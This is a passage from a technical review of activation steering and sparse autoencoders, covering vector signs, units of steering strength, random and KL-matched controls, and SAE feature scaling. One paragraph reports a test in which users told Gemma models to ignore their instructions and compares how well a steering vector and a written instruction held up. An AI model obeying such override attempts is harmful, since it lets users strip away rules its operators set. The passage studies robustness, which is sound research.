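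These averages leave out 12 of the 288 sets of three answers because a steered Llama 3.1 model never stopped writing. Seven of these failures came from subtracting the refusal vector and five from adding the hallucination vector, so each vector also caused this failure in only one direction.

Raj's control experiments also need separate results for addition and subtraction. Random vectors of equal length had an average gain near zero across both signs, compared with 0.124 for the real vectors. If adding or subtracting a random vector lowered a behaviour by 0.05 either way, the gain would be −0.05 for addition and +0.05 for subtraction, and the two would cancel. The control shows that random vectors cannot reproduce the real vectors' overall gain, but it cannot rule out a sign-independent effect in the addition or subtraction results.

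### A vector trained for both signs

If the opposite vector does not automatically produce the opposite behaviour, researchers can try to train for that behaviour. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced reference-free preference steering (RePS) for this purpose. The training data pair an ordinary answer to an instruction with one that includes a concept, such as apple trees. RePS trains the vector so that adding it makes the model prefer the answer with the concept, and a second intervention makes it prefer the ordinary answer.

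For a single steering vector w, the second intervention is a one-sided projection. It replaces the activation h with

h − [max(0, h·w) / (w·w)] w.

Unlike ordinary projection, this version depends on the sign of w. It turns h = (3, 4) into (0, 4) if w is (2, 0), but leaves h unchanged if w is (−2, 0), because the dot product is then negative. It also differs from subtraction because it stops when the component along w reaches zero. Subtracting (2, 0) from (0, 4) gives (−2, 4), which goes beyond the absence of the concept into a region that may have no meaning for the model, since a text with no apple trees can't contain fewer.

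RePS therefore never subtracts the vector during training. Wu's group subtracted it afterwards to test whether negative coefficients would suppress a concept that the prompt was written to elicit. A language model scored each response from 0 to 2 for avoiding the concept, for following the instruction and for writing fluently, and the group took the harmonic mean of the three scores. They compared RePS with a vector trained only to make answers containing the concept more likely, and with a written instruction to avoid the concept.

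| Model | Written instruction | Vector trained on the positive side only | RePS vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 10 | 1.397 | 1.211 | 1.205 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 1.396 | 0.936 | 0.929 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 1.447 | 1.154 | 1.100 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 | 1.431 | 0.862 | 0.834 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.297 | 0.912 | 1.035 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.258 | 0.940 | 1.031 |

Two-sided training did not help at negative coefficients on the Gemma 2 models. It raised scores by 0.12 and 0.09 on the larger Gemma 3 models, but the written instruction scored higher than both vectors on every model. When users told the model to ignore its instructions, however, the RePS vector did better than an instruction placed before the user's message. In that test, which used 20 rule-like concepts, the vector scored 0.870 against 0.427 on Gemma 3 12B, and 0.734 against 0.275 on the 27B model.

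The suppression comparison does not include an unsteered model, so we can't tell how much subtracting the vector reduced each concept, or whether that reduction matched the increase from adding it. The comparison supports the claim that one vector can be used to both promote and suppress a concept, which is weaker than the claim that adding and subtracting it have equal and opposite effects.

An earlier method, bi-directional preference optimization (BiPO), builds symmetry into training by drawing coefficients between −1 and 1 and swapping which answer is preferred when the coefficient is negative. When Wu and colleagues tested positive steering on Gemma 2, BiPO vectors scored between 0.17 and 0.22 and RePS vectors between 0.61 and 0.89. Wu's group suspects that BiPO scored low partly because it also keeps the steered model close to the original, so the comparison does not show that symmetry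 is harmful.

### Choosing the sign after seeing the results

If adding v fails, a researcher can try subtracting it and report whichever sign works, but this makes useless vectors look effective. If the effects of random vectors are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation s, picking the better sign for each vector raises the average effect from zero to about 0.8s. A one-sided significance test at the 5% level then passes 10% of useless vectors. Picking the better sign when scoring a probe inflates its accuracy in the same way.

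The usual reply is that the sign is a setting to tune, like the layer or the size of the coefficient, and that researchers may choose it freely on separate data. Someone who wants a less sycophantic model doesn't care whether adding or subtracting a vector achieves it. Kelkar and colleagues followed this approach. On tuning questions, they chose the coefficient, including its sign, at which each role vector differed most from random vectors in the expected direction. They then fixed the coefficient and measured its effect on test questions. The tuning and test questions were not fully separate, because they combined tuning results from several random splits, and 12% to 15% of the test questions in each split had been used for tuning in another. They disclose this overlap but have not measured its effect.

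Choosing the sign on separate tuning data supports one claim, that this vector with this sign reduces sycophancy. A sign that did better on the tuning questions only by chance should lose its advantage on new ones.

A claim about what a vector means needs more evidence than a steering result that holds on test questions. On Gemma, adding the Scientist and Contrarian vectors reduced sycophancy, as their names suggest. On Qwen, tuning selected negative coefficients for both, so steering away from these roles made the model less sycophantic. Both results held on the test questions, but together they contradict the idea that steering towards a critical role reduces sycophancy. Roles with the opposite character also did not have the opposite effect. On Gemma, adding the vectors for Peacekeeper, Pacifist and Collaborator changed the sycophancy score by −0.05, +0.10 and +0.05, while adding those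 for Skeptic, Devil's Advocate and Judge lowered it by 0.52 to 0.71.

The main analysis leaves out the Scientist and Contrarian roles, partly because their signs differed between the models. The other three critical roles had 68% of the targeted sycophancy vector's effect on Gemma. Including Scientist and Contrarian would reduce this to 59%. The paper reports the omitted results and warns that omitting them may introduce selection effects.

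Tuning on separate data also leaves a problem with the comparison to random vectors. Most random vectors have some real effect on a model's answers, so one of their two signs will usually reduce sycophancy on new questions too. If tuning chooses the role vector's sign, it should also choose the sign of each random vector. Kelkar's group gave the random vectors the same sign as the role vectors, which is the right control only when the sign is fixed in advance.

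A fairer comparison would choose the better sign for each random vector, and the published figures allow a rough estimate of the result. If the spread between random vectors comes entirely from the part of the response that reverses when the sign is flipped, they would then lower the sycophancy score by an average of about 0.3 on Gemma and 1.6 on Qwen. The three critical roles lowered it by 0.52 to 0.71 on Gemma, well beyond the random vectors. On Qwen they lowered it by 1.70 to 2.27, and the weakest, Judge, would barely differ from an average random vector with the better sign.

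## Units of steering strength

Kelkar and colleagues steered Gemma 2 27B with a coefficient of 2,000 and Qwen 3 32B with a coefficient of 200. They had scaled all their vectors to length 1, so the vector added to Gemma was ten times as long. They searched a range of coefficients ten times lower for Qwen because its activations are shorter at the layer they steered, so the longer vector doesn't mean that they steered Gemma more strongly.

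### Why a coefficient needs two lengths

A coefficient of 4 adds a vector of length 8 if the steering vector has length 2, and one of length 400 if it has length 100.

What a vector of length 8 does then depends on the length of the activation. Suppose the two are at right angles.

| Length of activation | Relative strength | Angle the activation turns | New length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 / 20 = 0.40 | 21.8° | 21.5 |
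| 200 | 8 / 200 = 0.04 | 2.3° | 200.2 |

The ratio matters because most language models rescale the activation to a standard length before each layer uses it. If that length is 1, the added vector contributes a component of 0.37 in the first case and 0.04 in the second. Turning the longer activation by 21.8 degrees would require a coefficient of 40.

Activations usually grow longer as they pass through a model, because each layer adds its output to the residual stream. *Control Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which credits this observation to earlier work by Heimersheim and Turner, measured the growth in Gemma 2 2B on multiple-choice exam questions. The paper uses this growth to explain why the same coefficient has different effects at different layers. Large coefficients lowered accuracy at the early layers, where activations are shortest. The growth can also be abrupt, as in a 2-billion-parameter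 model for which *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports an activation length of about 75 at layer 22 and 188 at layer 24. A vector of length 8 would have a relative strength of 0.11 at layer 22 and 0.04 at layer 24.

Differences between model families can be larger still. In *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), steering needed coefficients of 8 to 14 on a Llama model and 200 to 1,200 on a Gemma model. The paper attributes the gap mainly to vector length, because the vectors have length 1 in one model's dictionary and varying lengths in the other's. But this conflicts with the paper's steering formula, which divides every vector by its own length before multiplying by the coefficient, so the coefficient is the length of the added vector in both models. A difference in activation length is a likelier cause.

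### An apparent scaling law

*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, by Yuqi Wu, Shengming Zhao and Jie Chen, reports an apparent scaling law based on an audit of 17 models from five families, ranging from 0.6 to 72 billion parameters.

The researchers built a difference-in-means vector for each of a set of concepts, such as Paris, from sentences about the concept and neutral sentences. They added the vector to the model's activations on neutral prompts and measured how much more likely the concept became. At first they used a default method, adding the raw vector with the same coefficient and at the same relative depth in every model, and measuring the probability of the concept's first token. Across five Qwen3 models, the increase in probability grew steadily with model size, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

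The ratio of the vector's length to the activation's length varied between 0.12 and 0.27 but did not rise steadily with model size, so it cannot by itself explain a steady rise.

Wu, Zhao and Chen then changed all three parts of the recipe. They scaled each vector to length 1 and set the strength as a fraction of the activation's length. They measured the log-probability of the concept's words minus that of a matched control's, for instance Paris against Tokyo. They used some of 24 concepts to choose the layer and strength for each model, and tested those choices on the rest. A concept passed if its own vector made its words more likely relative to the control's, the control's vector did the opposite, and random vectors did not have the effect.

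| Qwen3 model | Pass rate at one fixed layer and strength | Pass rate with held-out selection | Average effect with held-out selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.50 | 0.71 | 9.4 |
| 1.7B | 0.88 | 1.00 | 17.2 |
| 4B | 0.25 | 0.79 | 6.9 |
| 8B | 0.50 | 0.79 | 13.2 |
| 14B | 0.25 | 0.75 | 13.1 |

The fixed setting in this table already used relative strength: the added vector was as long as the activation and was applied two thirds of the way through each model. The pass rates still vary erratically and could suggest that larger models are harder to steer. With held-out selection, every model did best at about 80% of its depth, and the apparent collapse disappeared. Comparing the two sets of pass rates row by row would be misleading because they come from different procedures, but they show that a better unit cannot make up for a badly chosen layer.

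With held-out selection, the average effect rose by 0.31 for each doubling of model size, with a 95% interval from −0.11 to +0.73. The largest model is about 4.5 doublings above the smallest, so the top of the interval would mean a total rise of about 3.3, compared with an average effect of 12. The authors report no detectable trend, but they don't treat this as proof that size is irrelevant. They estimate that ruling out a rise of 0.3 per doubling would require three to four times as many concepts or models.

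The interval probably understates the uncertainty, because the researchers resampled the concepts but not the models. An ordinary regression on the five average effects in the table gives nearly the same slope, with an interval from about −3.7 to +4.3. Five separately trained models are too few to determine how steerability changes with size.

### What produced the rise

Wu, Zhao and Chen tested which part of the default recipe was responsible. They kept the new measure and the 24 concepts, and combined raw or relative units with a layer and strength that were either fixed or selected on held-out data. None of the four combinations showed a significant trend. The slope was +0.22 (interval −0.02 to +0.62) with raw units and a fixed setting, and +0.31 (interval −2.87 to +4.05) with relative units and held-out selection. The intervals are wide partly because this test used three prompts per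 concept instead of six.

Raw units were therefore not enough to produce a significant rise once the measure had changed. The authors conclude that units, measure and operating point jointly produced the rise, and that correcting any one of them removes it. The experiment supports only part of this conclusion, because all four combinations used the new measure and so could not show what relative units alone would have done to the original one. The interval for raw units and a fixed setting also only just includes zero, so it is weak evidence that the trend had disappeared.

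The apparent scaling law is an artefact, since it disappeared under changes that a real one should have survived. The paper produced it deliberately to show how easily a default recipe gives a misleading result. It stresses that no one in the steering literature had claimed that steerability emerges with scale, and that the one systematic study across model sizes had found steering weaker in larger models. The paper also argues that raw units could just as easily create a false decline, so the earlier finding is open to the same doubt.

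### Four ways to state the strength

Researchers measure steering strength in at least four units, and a strength of 0.5 means something different in each. For example, two behaviours might have difference-in-means vectors of lengths 2 and 6 at a layer where the average activation has length 40 and the token being steered has an activation of length 50.

| Unit | Length added at 0.5, first behaviour | Length added at 0.5, second behaviour | Information the number leaves out |
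|---|---|---|---|
| Raw coefficient | 1 | 3 | Both lengths |
| Common vector length within the layer | 2 | 2 | Each vector's own length, and the activation's |
| Fraction of the average activation length | 20 | 20 | Each vector's own length, and differences between tokens |
| Fraction of the token's own length | 25 | 25 | Each vector's own length, and the distance moved |

The raw coefficient is the least informative number by itself, but it has a natural meaning when the steering vector is a difference in means, because a coefficient of 1 then adds the full difference between the two class averages. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) deliberately keeps this unit. The study adds a fear vector to a vision-language model that judges from photographs whether earthquake-damaged buildings are safe. A coefficient of 0.5 adds half the average difference between the model's activations on frightening and neutral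 scenes, which raised the share of unsafe buildings the model flagged from 27% to 76%.

The paper argues against using the activation's length as the unit. Activations at the three layers studied had lengths of 244 to 391, while the vectors had lengths of 33 to 59, so a strength of 1 would have been about seven times any contrast in the data. This is a good reason to avoid a relative strength of 1, but not to reject the unit, because a relative strength of 0.07 would have been the same intervention as a coefficient of 0.5. The advantage of the raw coefficient here is that readers can see how the intervention compares in size with a difference that occurs naturally.

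Even so, steering by one natural contrast does not have an equally strong effect for every concept. In a separate emotion-recognition test, the model could still do the task with half a contrast of fear added. Adding half a contrast of sadness made it answer "sadness" for almost every image, and its accuracy fell to chance. Both vectors came from the same layers of the same model.

Raj uses a common length within each layer. At each layer, Raj averages the lengths of the vectors for seven behaviours and rescales every vector to that average, m. A coefficient then moves the activation equally far for all seven. To compare layers and models, Raj also divides by the average length r of unsteered activations at the layer:

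relative strength = |coefficient| × m / r.

With m = 4, r = 40 and a coefficient of 2, the relative strength is 0.2. A coefficient of −2 gives the same result because the formula takes an absolute value, so Raj also defines a signed version. The meaning of the coefficient depends on which behaviours are in the study. Adding an eighth behaviour with a very long vector would raise m, so the same coefficient of 1 would steer more strongly for the other seven, and their relative strength would increase.

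Rescaling difference-in-means vectors to a common length also removes the information in their original lengths. A vector from pairs whose differences point in conflicting directions then moves activations as far as one from pairs that agree. This lets a researcher compare how well directions work at equal distance, but readers can't tell how far the examples themselves differ unless the paper also reports the original lengths.

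### Average length or each token's own

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* scales the added vector by the length of each token's activation, so the vector's length varies between tokens. At a strength of 0.4, the added vector has length 8 for an activation of length 20 and length 80 for an activation of length 200.

The choice between the average length and the token's own length matters little if activations at a layer have similar lengths. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) checked this on the last token of 5,918 question-and-answer pairs in eight models. After the first three layers, the standard deviation of the lengths was at most 8.5% of the mean in the four main models and at most 14.6% in all eight. With a spread of 8.5%, a push with a relative strength of 0.40 for an activation of average length has a relative strength of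 0.37 for one that is one standard deviation longer. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) found that the spread shrinks in wider models, roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of entries in the activation.

The last token of a prompt is a favourable case. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* reports a larger spread of lengths at most layers in Gemma models and suggests that where Gemma places its rescaling steps may be the cause. It also reports that the first token of a prompt has a distinct distribution of lengths in Llama and Qwen models. Including that token can distort the average, and steering by a fraction of each token's length moves the first token by a different distance from the rest. A relative strength is therefore ambiguous unless the paper specifies which tokens the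 average covers.

Relative strength also doesn't reflect how many times the vector is added. Some studies add it at one token, others at every position, and some at several layers. The residual stream carries each addition forward, so adding a vector at three neighbouring layers can produce a total displacement close to three times as long as adding it at one.

### Turning and stretching

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* states that its strength means the same at every layer and in every model. That is true of the distance moved as a share of the activation's length. It is not true of the result, because adding a vector both turns and stretches the activation, and the mixture depends on where the activation started. If η is the relative strength and c is the cosine between the activation and the steering vector, then

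new length / old length = √(1 + 2ηc + η²)

new cosine = (c + η) / √(1 + 2ηc + η²).

At a relative strength of 0.4, three activations with different starting angles end up as follows.

| Starting angle to the steering vector | Turn | New length as a multiple of the old |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 16.1° | 1.25 |
| 90° | 21.8° | 1.08 |
| 120° | 23.4° | 0.87 |

Georgii Aparin and Tatiana Gaintseva argue that one number cannot describe steering's effects on both the angle and the length of activations, and that researchers should report the two separately. They tested seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on truthfulness, toxicity and two sets of texts with positive or negative sentiment. They found that the information about these concepts lies in the angle. Probes trained on activations scaled to length 1 did about as well as probes trained on the originals, while probes trained only on the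 length performed near chance.

Length still affected the quality of the text. Aparin and Gaintseva rotated every activation to a chosen cosine with the steering vector, then multiplied its length by a factor between 0.9 and 1.2. At a cosine of 0.7, raising the factor from 1.0 to 1.2 divided perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, by about 1.8 and changed scores on the concept by at most about 2.5 percentage points. The best factor could be higher, since 1.2 was the largest they tried. If an activation started at a right angle to the steering vector, adding enough of the vector to reach a cosine of 0.7 would lengthen the activation by 40%.

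The authors suggest that a longer activation has room for both the concept and everything else the model needs at that token. Another possible reason is that later layers add their outputs to the residual stream without scaling them to match, so those outputs change a longer activation proportionally less.

The evidence that length has a separate effect comes mainly from forcing every token to the same high cosine. When a fixed vector was added instead, restoring the original length afterwards made little difference at any strength. Relative strength may therefore be an adequate summary for this common method, though it doesn't show how far individual activations turn. The study steered at only one depth in each model, so the balance between the two effects may differ at other depths.

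### Matching vectors by their effect on the output

Instead of measuring the push, researchers can measure the disturbance it causes. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, adjust each vector's coefficient until it changes the model's predictions on unrelated prompts by a set amount. They measure the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical and grows as they move apart. For a small push of length a along a unit vector u,

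KL ≈ ½ a² × s(u),

where s(u) is the model's sensitivity in that direction. Two vectors of the same length can have very different sensitivities. To reach a divergence of 0.1, a direction with a sensitivity of 0.02 needs a push of length 3.2, and one with a sensitivity of 0.5 needs only 0.63. A norm-matched control, which has the same length as the vector under test, may therefore be a much weaker or stronger intervention.

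Raj compared 109 chosen steering settings with several kinds of controls, using 20 control vectors of each kind per setting. For each setting, Raj checked whether the real vector's gain exceeded the 97.5th percentile of the controls' gains.

| Control | Share of settings where the real vector exceeded the 97.5th percentile |
|---|---|
| Random vectors of equal length | 96% |
| Random vectors with equal KL divergence on unrelated prompts | 84% |
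| Vectors from pairs with randomly swapped labels, rescaled to equal length | 72% |

Most of the real vectors passed the tougher comparison, but they were somewhat less exceptional than the comparison with random vectors of equal length had suggested. The output match succeeded in at least 99% of attempts in three models and in 82% of attempts in Mistral.

In Luo and colleagues' main test, on sycophancy in Qwen3-14B, random vectors with matched divergence had on average 26.5% of the real vector's effect. This average reflects the model's response to disturbance in general. None of the 320 random vectors had as large an effect as the real one.

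Rescaling steering vectors discards their original lengths, which can make controls built by swapping labels misleading. Suppose 100 pairs all have the same difference, of length 2. If a researcher randomly swaps the labels within pairs, most of the differences cancel, and the average typically has a length of about 0.2 but still lies on the same line. Rescaling it to length 2 gives back the original vector or its opposite, so it isn't an independent control. Real pairs are less uniform, but the problem remains. In Luo and colleagues' data, a quarter of these controls had a cosine above 0.5 with the real vector, and the four that outperformed it had cosines between 0.80 and 0.93.

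Equal divergence also depends on conventions, such as which unrelated prompts the researchers use and how many tokens they count (16 in this case), and on the model. Luo and colleagues write that matching "fixes an operating point rather than a dose". The formula holds only for small pushes, so two vectors matched at one level of disturbance may not match at another.

### Whether any unit makes models comparable

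Relative strength removes one known source of error, the difference in activation length, but equal relative strengths can still have different effects. Wu, Zhao and Chen state this limit, and the best strength in their data varied from model to model. The effect of steering rose with strength up to a point, then fell as the output degraded. In one example with Llama 3.1 8B, a vector for Paris at relative strength 0.2 moved an ordinary story to a Parisian street, but at 0.35 the model repeated the word "Parisian". The main scoring grid started at 0.25, so a high score in the audit does not guarantee readable text at the same strength.

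The same relative strength has different effects at different depths, even within one model. Raj steered four models at seven depths, always with a relative strength of 0.20, and measured how much each behaviour's vector changed the other behaviours. The average size of the change was about 0.036 near 42% depth and between 0.006 and 0.016 at the other depths.

*Look Before You Steer* may be a more extreme case. Steering broke down at layer 24 of the smaller model. The paper attributes this to the longer activations there, which it says made its fixed coefficients apply about 2.5 times more force than at layer 22. Fixed coefficients would do that only if the method multiplies each one by the activation's length. In that case, the force relative to the activations was the same at both layers, and layer 24 was more sensitive to it. If the coefficients were plain multipliers, the force would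 have been weaker relative to the longer activations, and the breakdown would need another explanation.

Relative strength is more useful for predicting damage. Across 56 settings in Raj's study, its rank correlation with the loss of accuracy in predicting ordinary text was 0.82. Within single models, the correlation ranged from 0.56 to 0.91, so relative strength alone gives a reasonable estimate of the side effects, but a better one for some models than for others.

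Researchers can compare models without depending on the unit of steering strength by measuring how much each model's behaviour can change before a specified side effect becomes too large. Raj does this by limiting losses on three benchmarks. Doubling a vector and halving all its coefficients leaves the result unchanged. The search range still matters. Raj tried coefficients from −2 to 2, which cover different relative strengths in different models, so a model could look hard to steer because the search stopped too early.

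The answer also depends on the limit. When Raj allowed a loss of one percentage point, 32 of the 56 combinations of model, behaviour and sign had no usable setting. With a limit of five points, all 56 had one. The limit applies only to the three benchmarks, so accuracy on other tasks can fall further. With a three-point limit, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by an average of ten points, although the test had only 64 questions and most of the individual drops were within the margin of error.

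## Sign and scale in sparse autoencoders and neurons

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds thousands of directions at once, each with its own sign and length. It reconstructs an activation h as

ĥ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …,

where b is a constant vector, d₁ is the decoder vector of the first dictionary feature, and f₁ is that feature's activation value. Dividing f₁ by a number c and multiplying d₁ by c leaves the reconstruction unchanged, because (f₁/c)(c d₁) = f₁d₁.

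### A definite sign and a free scale

The part of the SAE that computes the values is the encoder. In the simplest kind,

f = ReLU(w · h + a),

where w holds the encoder's weights for the feature, a is a constant, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Dividing w and a by a positive c divides f by c, so the rescaled feature works exactly as before. With a negative c, the value would have to be negative whenever the feature was active, and ReLU cannot produce that. Each feature therefore has a definite sign within its SAE, and only its scale is free.

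In classical dictionary learning, an older method on which SAEs build, a feature's value can be negative, so the sign of its vector is as arbitrary as a PCA component's. Most SAEs allow only nonnegative values, so each decoder vector points the way the activation moves when its feature switches on. The opposite vector has no role because a value of zero already means that the feature is absent.

Some designs also restrict the scale. A JumpReLU SAE keeps a score only if it exceeds a threshold, so the threshold must be divided by c as well. A TopK SAE keeps the k highest scores on each token and sets the rest to zero, so rescaling one feature can change which features it keeps. For example, if k is 1 and two features score 3 and 2, halving the first feature's encoder weights lowers its score to 1.5, and the SAE selects the second feature instead. In a TopK encoder, only a factor common to all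 the features can be chosen freely.

### How longer decoder vectors evade a sparsity penalty

To keep most values at zero, many SAEs add a penalty on the sum of the values (an L1 penalty) to the training loss:

loss = ½ |h − ĥ|² + λ (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …).

Rescaling a feature changes the sparsity penalty but not the reconstruction error. With a penalty coefficient of λ = 0.5, a feature with a value of 3 and a decoder vector of length 1 adds 1.5 to the penalty. If the vector grows to length 100 and the value shrinks to 0.03, the reconstruction is the same, but the feature adds only 0.015. Training can therefore make the penalty arbitrarily small without switching off any features.

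One remedy is to fix every decoder vector at length 1. Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026) note in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* that classical sparse coding includes this condition. The other remedy is to weight each value in the penalty by the length of its vector, so that the feature's penalty is λ × f × |d|. In the example, the penalty is again 0.5 × 0.03 × 100 = 1.5, so lengthening the vector does not reduce it. This second remedy still lets the stored lengths vary, so anyone comparing values afterwards should divide each vector by its length and multiply its value by that length.

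Feature values depend on the penalty even when the vectors' lengths are fixed. In *AbsTopK*, Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025) derive the common encoders from penalties on the values. For a single feature whose vector has length 1, let u be the component of the activation along that vector. Under an L1 penalty with weight λ, the best value is u − λ, or zero if that is negative. A fixed penalty of λ for each active feature leads to JumpReLU, which keeps u in full if it is at least √(2λ) and otherwise gives zero.

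| Component along the vector | Value with an L1 penalty, λ = 0.5 | Value with a penalty per active feature, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 3 |

Even if the two SAEs had identical decoder vectors, a feature's activation could differ in strength between them, and the feature could be active in one and inactive in the other. Rescaling cannot reduce a penalty per active feature, because dividing a nonzero value by c never makes it zero.

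### Activation values, thresholds and multiples of the maximum

Because the scale is arbitrary, activation values and thresholds are not comparable between features unless all the decoder vectors have the same length. If the lengths differ, a researcher who counts the tokens on which each feature's activation exceeds 1 applies a different standard to each feature.

Researchers who steer with a feature often state the strength as a multiple of the feature's highest recorded value, such as ten times the maximum. The feature's arbitrary scale then has no effect, because rescaling multiplies the maximum and divides the vector by the same factor. But the same multiple can steer much more strongly with one feature than with another. Suppose the model's activation vector has length 40, and the largest recorded contributions of two features have lengths 2 and 20. Ten times the maximum adds a vector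 of length 20 for the first feature and 200 for the second, which are 0.5 and 5 times the length of the activation vector.

The maximum also depends on the text the researcher searched, because adding text can raise it but never lower it. It varies with the SAE's penalty too. In the table above, the same component of 3 gives a maximum of 2.5 in one SAE and 3 in the other.

Many SAEs work on rescaled activations. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) follows a standard recipe and scales its inputs to length 1. If the original activation had length 40, a value of 0.5 on a unit decoder vector corresponds to a contribution of length 20 in the model. A researcher who forgets to multiply by 40 adds a vector of length 0.5, about 1% of the activation's length, and may conclude that the feature has no effect on behaviour.

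Forgetting to normalise the input can make an inactive feature look strongly active. For example, if a feature's encoder weights give 0.2 on the normalised activation and the encoder adds a constant of −0.3, the total is −0.1 and the feature is off. On the original activation, the weights give 8 and the total is 7.7, so the feature looks strongly active. If normalisation scales each activation by its own length, (3, 4) and (30, 40) produce the same feature values, so the researcher has to store the lengths to convert back to the model's units.

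Reconstruction error also depends on the scale of the activations. In one comparison by Wieciech and colleagues, a new SAE explained an extra 1.6% of the variance in Pythia-1B and an extra 2.2% in SmolLM3-3B. The raw squared error fell by 0.0024 in Pythia and 0.0001 in SmolLM3. The improvement in SmolLM3 was larger as a share of variance but 24 times smaller in squared error, because SmolLM3's activations vary much less.

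### Whether one feature should cover two opposites

Zhu and colleagues argue that forbidding negative feature values harms SAEs. Suppose a model represents "male" and "female" as opposite directions along one line. A single feature that could take negative values would cover both, but an ordinary SAE needs one feature with vector d and another with −d. Their alternative, AbsTopK, keeps the k scores with the largest absolute values, whether positive or negative. In one of their examples, a feature is positive on "man" and negative on "woman" in otherwise identical sentences. Allowing negative values makes a feature's sign arbitrary, because negating both its value f and its vector d leaves the product unchanged, (−f)(−d) = fd.

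They trained TopK, JumpReLU and AbsTopK SAEs on four models with up to 4 billion parameters. AbsTopK had the lowest reconstruction error at most levels of sparsity. On SAEBench, a set of tests for SAEs, it scored highest in all eight combinations of model and layer at removing spurious correlations, such as the link between a person's gender and profession. It also came first in all eight on a test of whether removing a feature affects only the intended concept. There are exceptions to the paper's claim that AbsTopK is better across the whole suite. For example, TopK and JumpReLU both beat it at recovering known concepts from a few features in two of the eight combinations.

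Steering with AbsTopK worked about as well as steering with a difference in means. On HarmBench, scored here so that higher means safer responses to harmful requests, AbsTopK raised Qwen3 4B from 17.0 to 81.3 at one layer and 79.0 at another. The difference in means reached 80.6 and 80.0.

These comparisons gave each SAE the same number of features, but an AbsTopK feature can point in either of two opposite directions, so AbsTopK had twice as many directions to choose from. It could do better for that reason alone, or because models store opposite concepts along the same line.

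### Evidence from repeated training

Nelson and colleagues used AbsTopK as one step towards SAEs that learn the same dictionary every time. They trained each design several times from different random starting points, on synthetic data and on activations from the language model Pythia-160M and the vision model DINOv2. The similarity columns show the average absolute cosine between dictionaries from separate runs.

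| Data | Error, TopK | Error, AbsTopK | Similarity, TopK | Similarity, AbsTopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, random features | 0.447 | 0.318 | 0.606 | 0.935 |
| Synthetic, clustered features | 0.357 | 0.303 | 0.633 | 0.804 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.166 | 0.177 | 0.813 | 0.873 |
| DINOv2 | 0.217 | 0.235 | 0.836 | 0.862 |

AbsTopK was clearly better on the synthetic data, but the researchers had generated those data from features that were negative as often as positive, and a TopK SAE needs two features to represent each of these. On the real activations, AbsTopK's error was 7% to 8% higher than TopK's, even though it had the same number of features and therefore twice as many rays. Nelson and colleagues note the conflict with the earlier results and suggest that differences in training may explain it. The two groups also used different models and sparsity levels. On Pythia-160M, Nelson's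 SAEs kept 40 features active for 768-dimensional activations, while Zhu's main settings kept about one feature active for every ten dimensions.

For any fixed dictionary, allowing negative values can't worsen the best possible reconstruction, because the SAE could still use only nonnegative ones. The higher error must therefore come from the encoder or training, and it doesn't show that opposites need separate features. A simple encoder may do poorly because AbsTopK selects a feature whenever the activation points strongly away from its vector, even if the opposite direction means nothing. Consistent with this, a version with negative values and a more powerful encoder had the lowest error on both real datasets (0.148 and 0.191). But that version also had an extra penalty on the dictionary, and the researchers didn't test TopK with the same encoder, so the cause of the improvement is unclear.

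AbsTopK dictionaries were more stable in all four cases. The absolute cosine counts d and −d as a match, which is correct for AbsTopK but can overstate TopK's stability, because TopK treats them as different features. Ignoring signs therefore doesn't explain why AbsTopK was more stable.

The spurious-correlation test gave the opposite result to Zhu's, with TopK scoring 0.381 and AbsTopK 0.330. Nelson and colleagues point out that the test removes a concept by setting features to zero, which may favour TopK. Zero means that the concept is absent in a TopK SAE, but it is the midpoint of a feature that runs from "woman" to "man". Another SAEBench test, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge of biology, sets the chosen features to negative values. An ordinary SAE never produces negative values, so the test moves activations outside the range covered by the SAE's training. In AbsTopK, the same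 edit could turn on the opposite concept.

### Half as many features, each with two signs

Wieciech and colleagues tested the capacity argument directly with a sign-aware gated SAE. Each feature stays off in a zone around zero and can be positive or negative beyond it, with the same decoder vector for both signs. If a fraction p of all features came in exact opposite pairs, this SAE would need only 1 − p/2 times as many features as a standard one. For activations with 2,048 dimensions, the reduction in features would remove more parameters than the sign-aware design adds once p exceeded about 0.3%.

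They trained SAEs on three kinds of activation in each of two models, and compared a sign-aware SAE with 16,384 features to ordinary gated SAEs of the same size and twice the size. The table gives the share of variance explained by the sign-aware SAE minus the share explained by each gated SAE, with 64 features active on average.

| Activations | Model | Against the same size | Against twice the size |
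|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward output | Pythia-1B | +0.017 | +0.016 |
| Feed-forward output | SmolLM3-3B | +0.013 | +0.022 |
| Attention output | Pythia-1B | −0.008 | −0.008 |
| Attention output | SmolLM3-3B | −0.006 | −0.007 |
| Residual stream | Pythia-1B | +0.0001 | +0.0005 |
| Residual stream | SmolLM3-3B | −0.002 | −0.001 |

The sign-aware SAE matched an ordinary SAE of twice its size, but this does not prove that one signed feature can replace two ordinary ones. The two comparison columns are almost the same, so doubling the ordinary SAE barely helped it, and on SmolLM3's feed-forward output it did worse. Most of the larger SAE's features were dead, meaning they never switched on. On Pythia's feed-forward output, when both SAEs preserved the model's predictions equally well, 73% of the larger SAE's features were dead, against 0.4% of the sign-aware SAE's. That left about 8,800 working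 features in the larger SAE and 16,300 in the sign-aware one. Negative values may be valuable here because they keep features alive during training, whether or not the model stores opposites along one line. In the residual stream, where much of the research on directions takes place, negative values made almost no difference to reconstruction.

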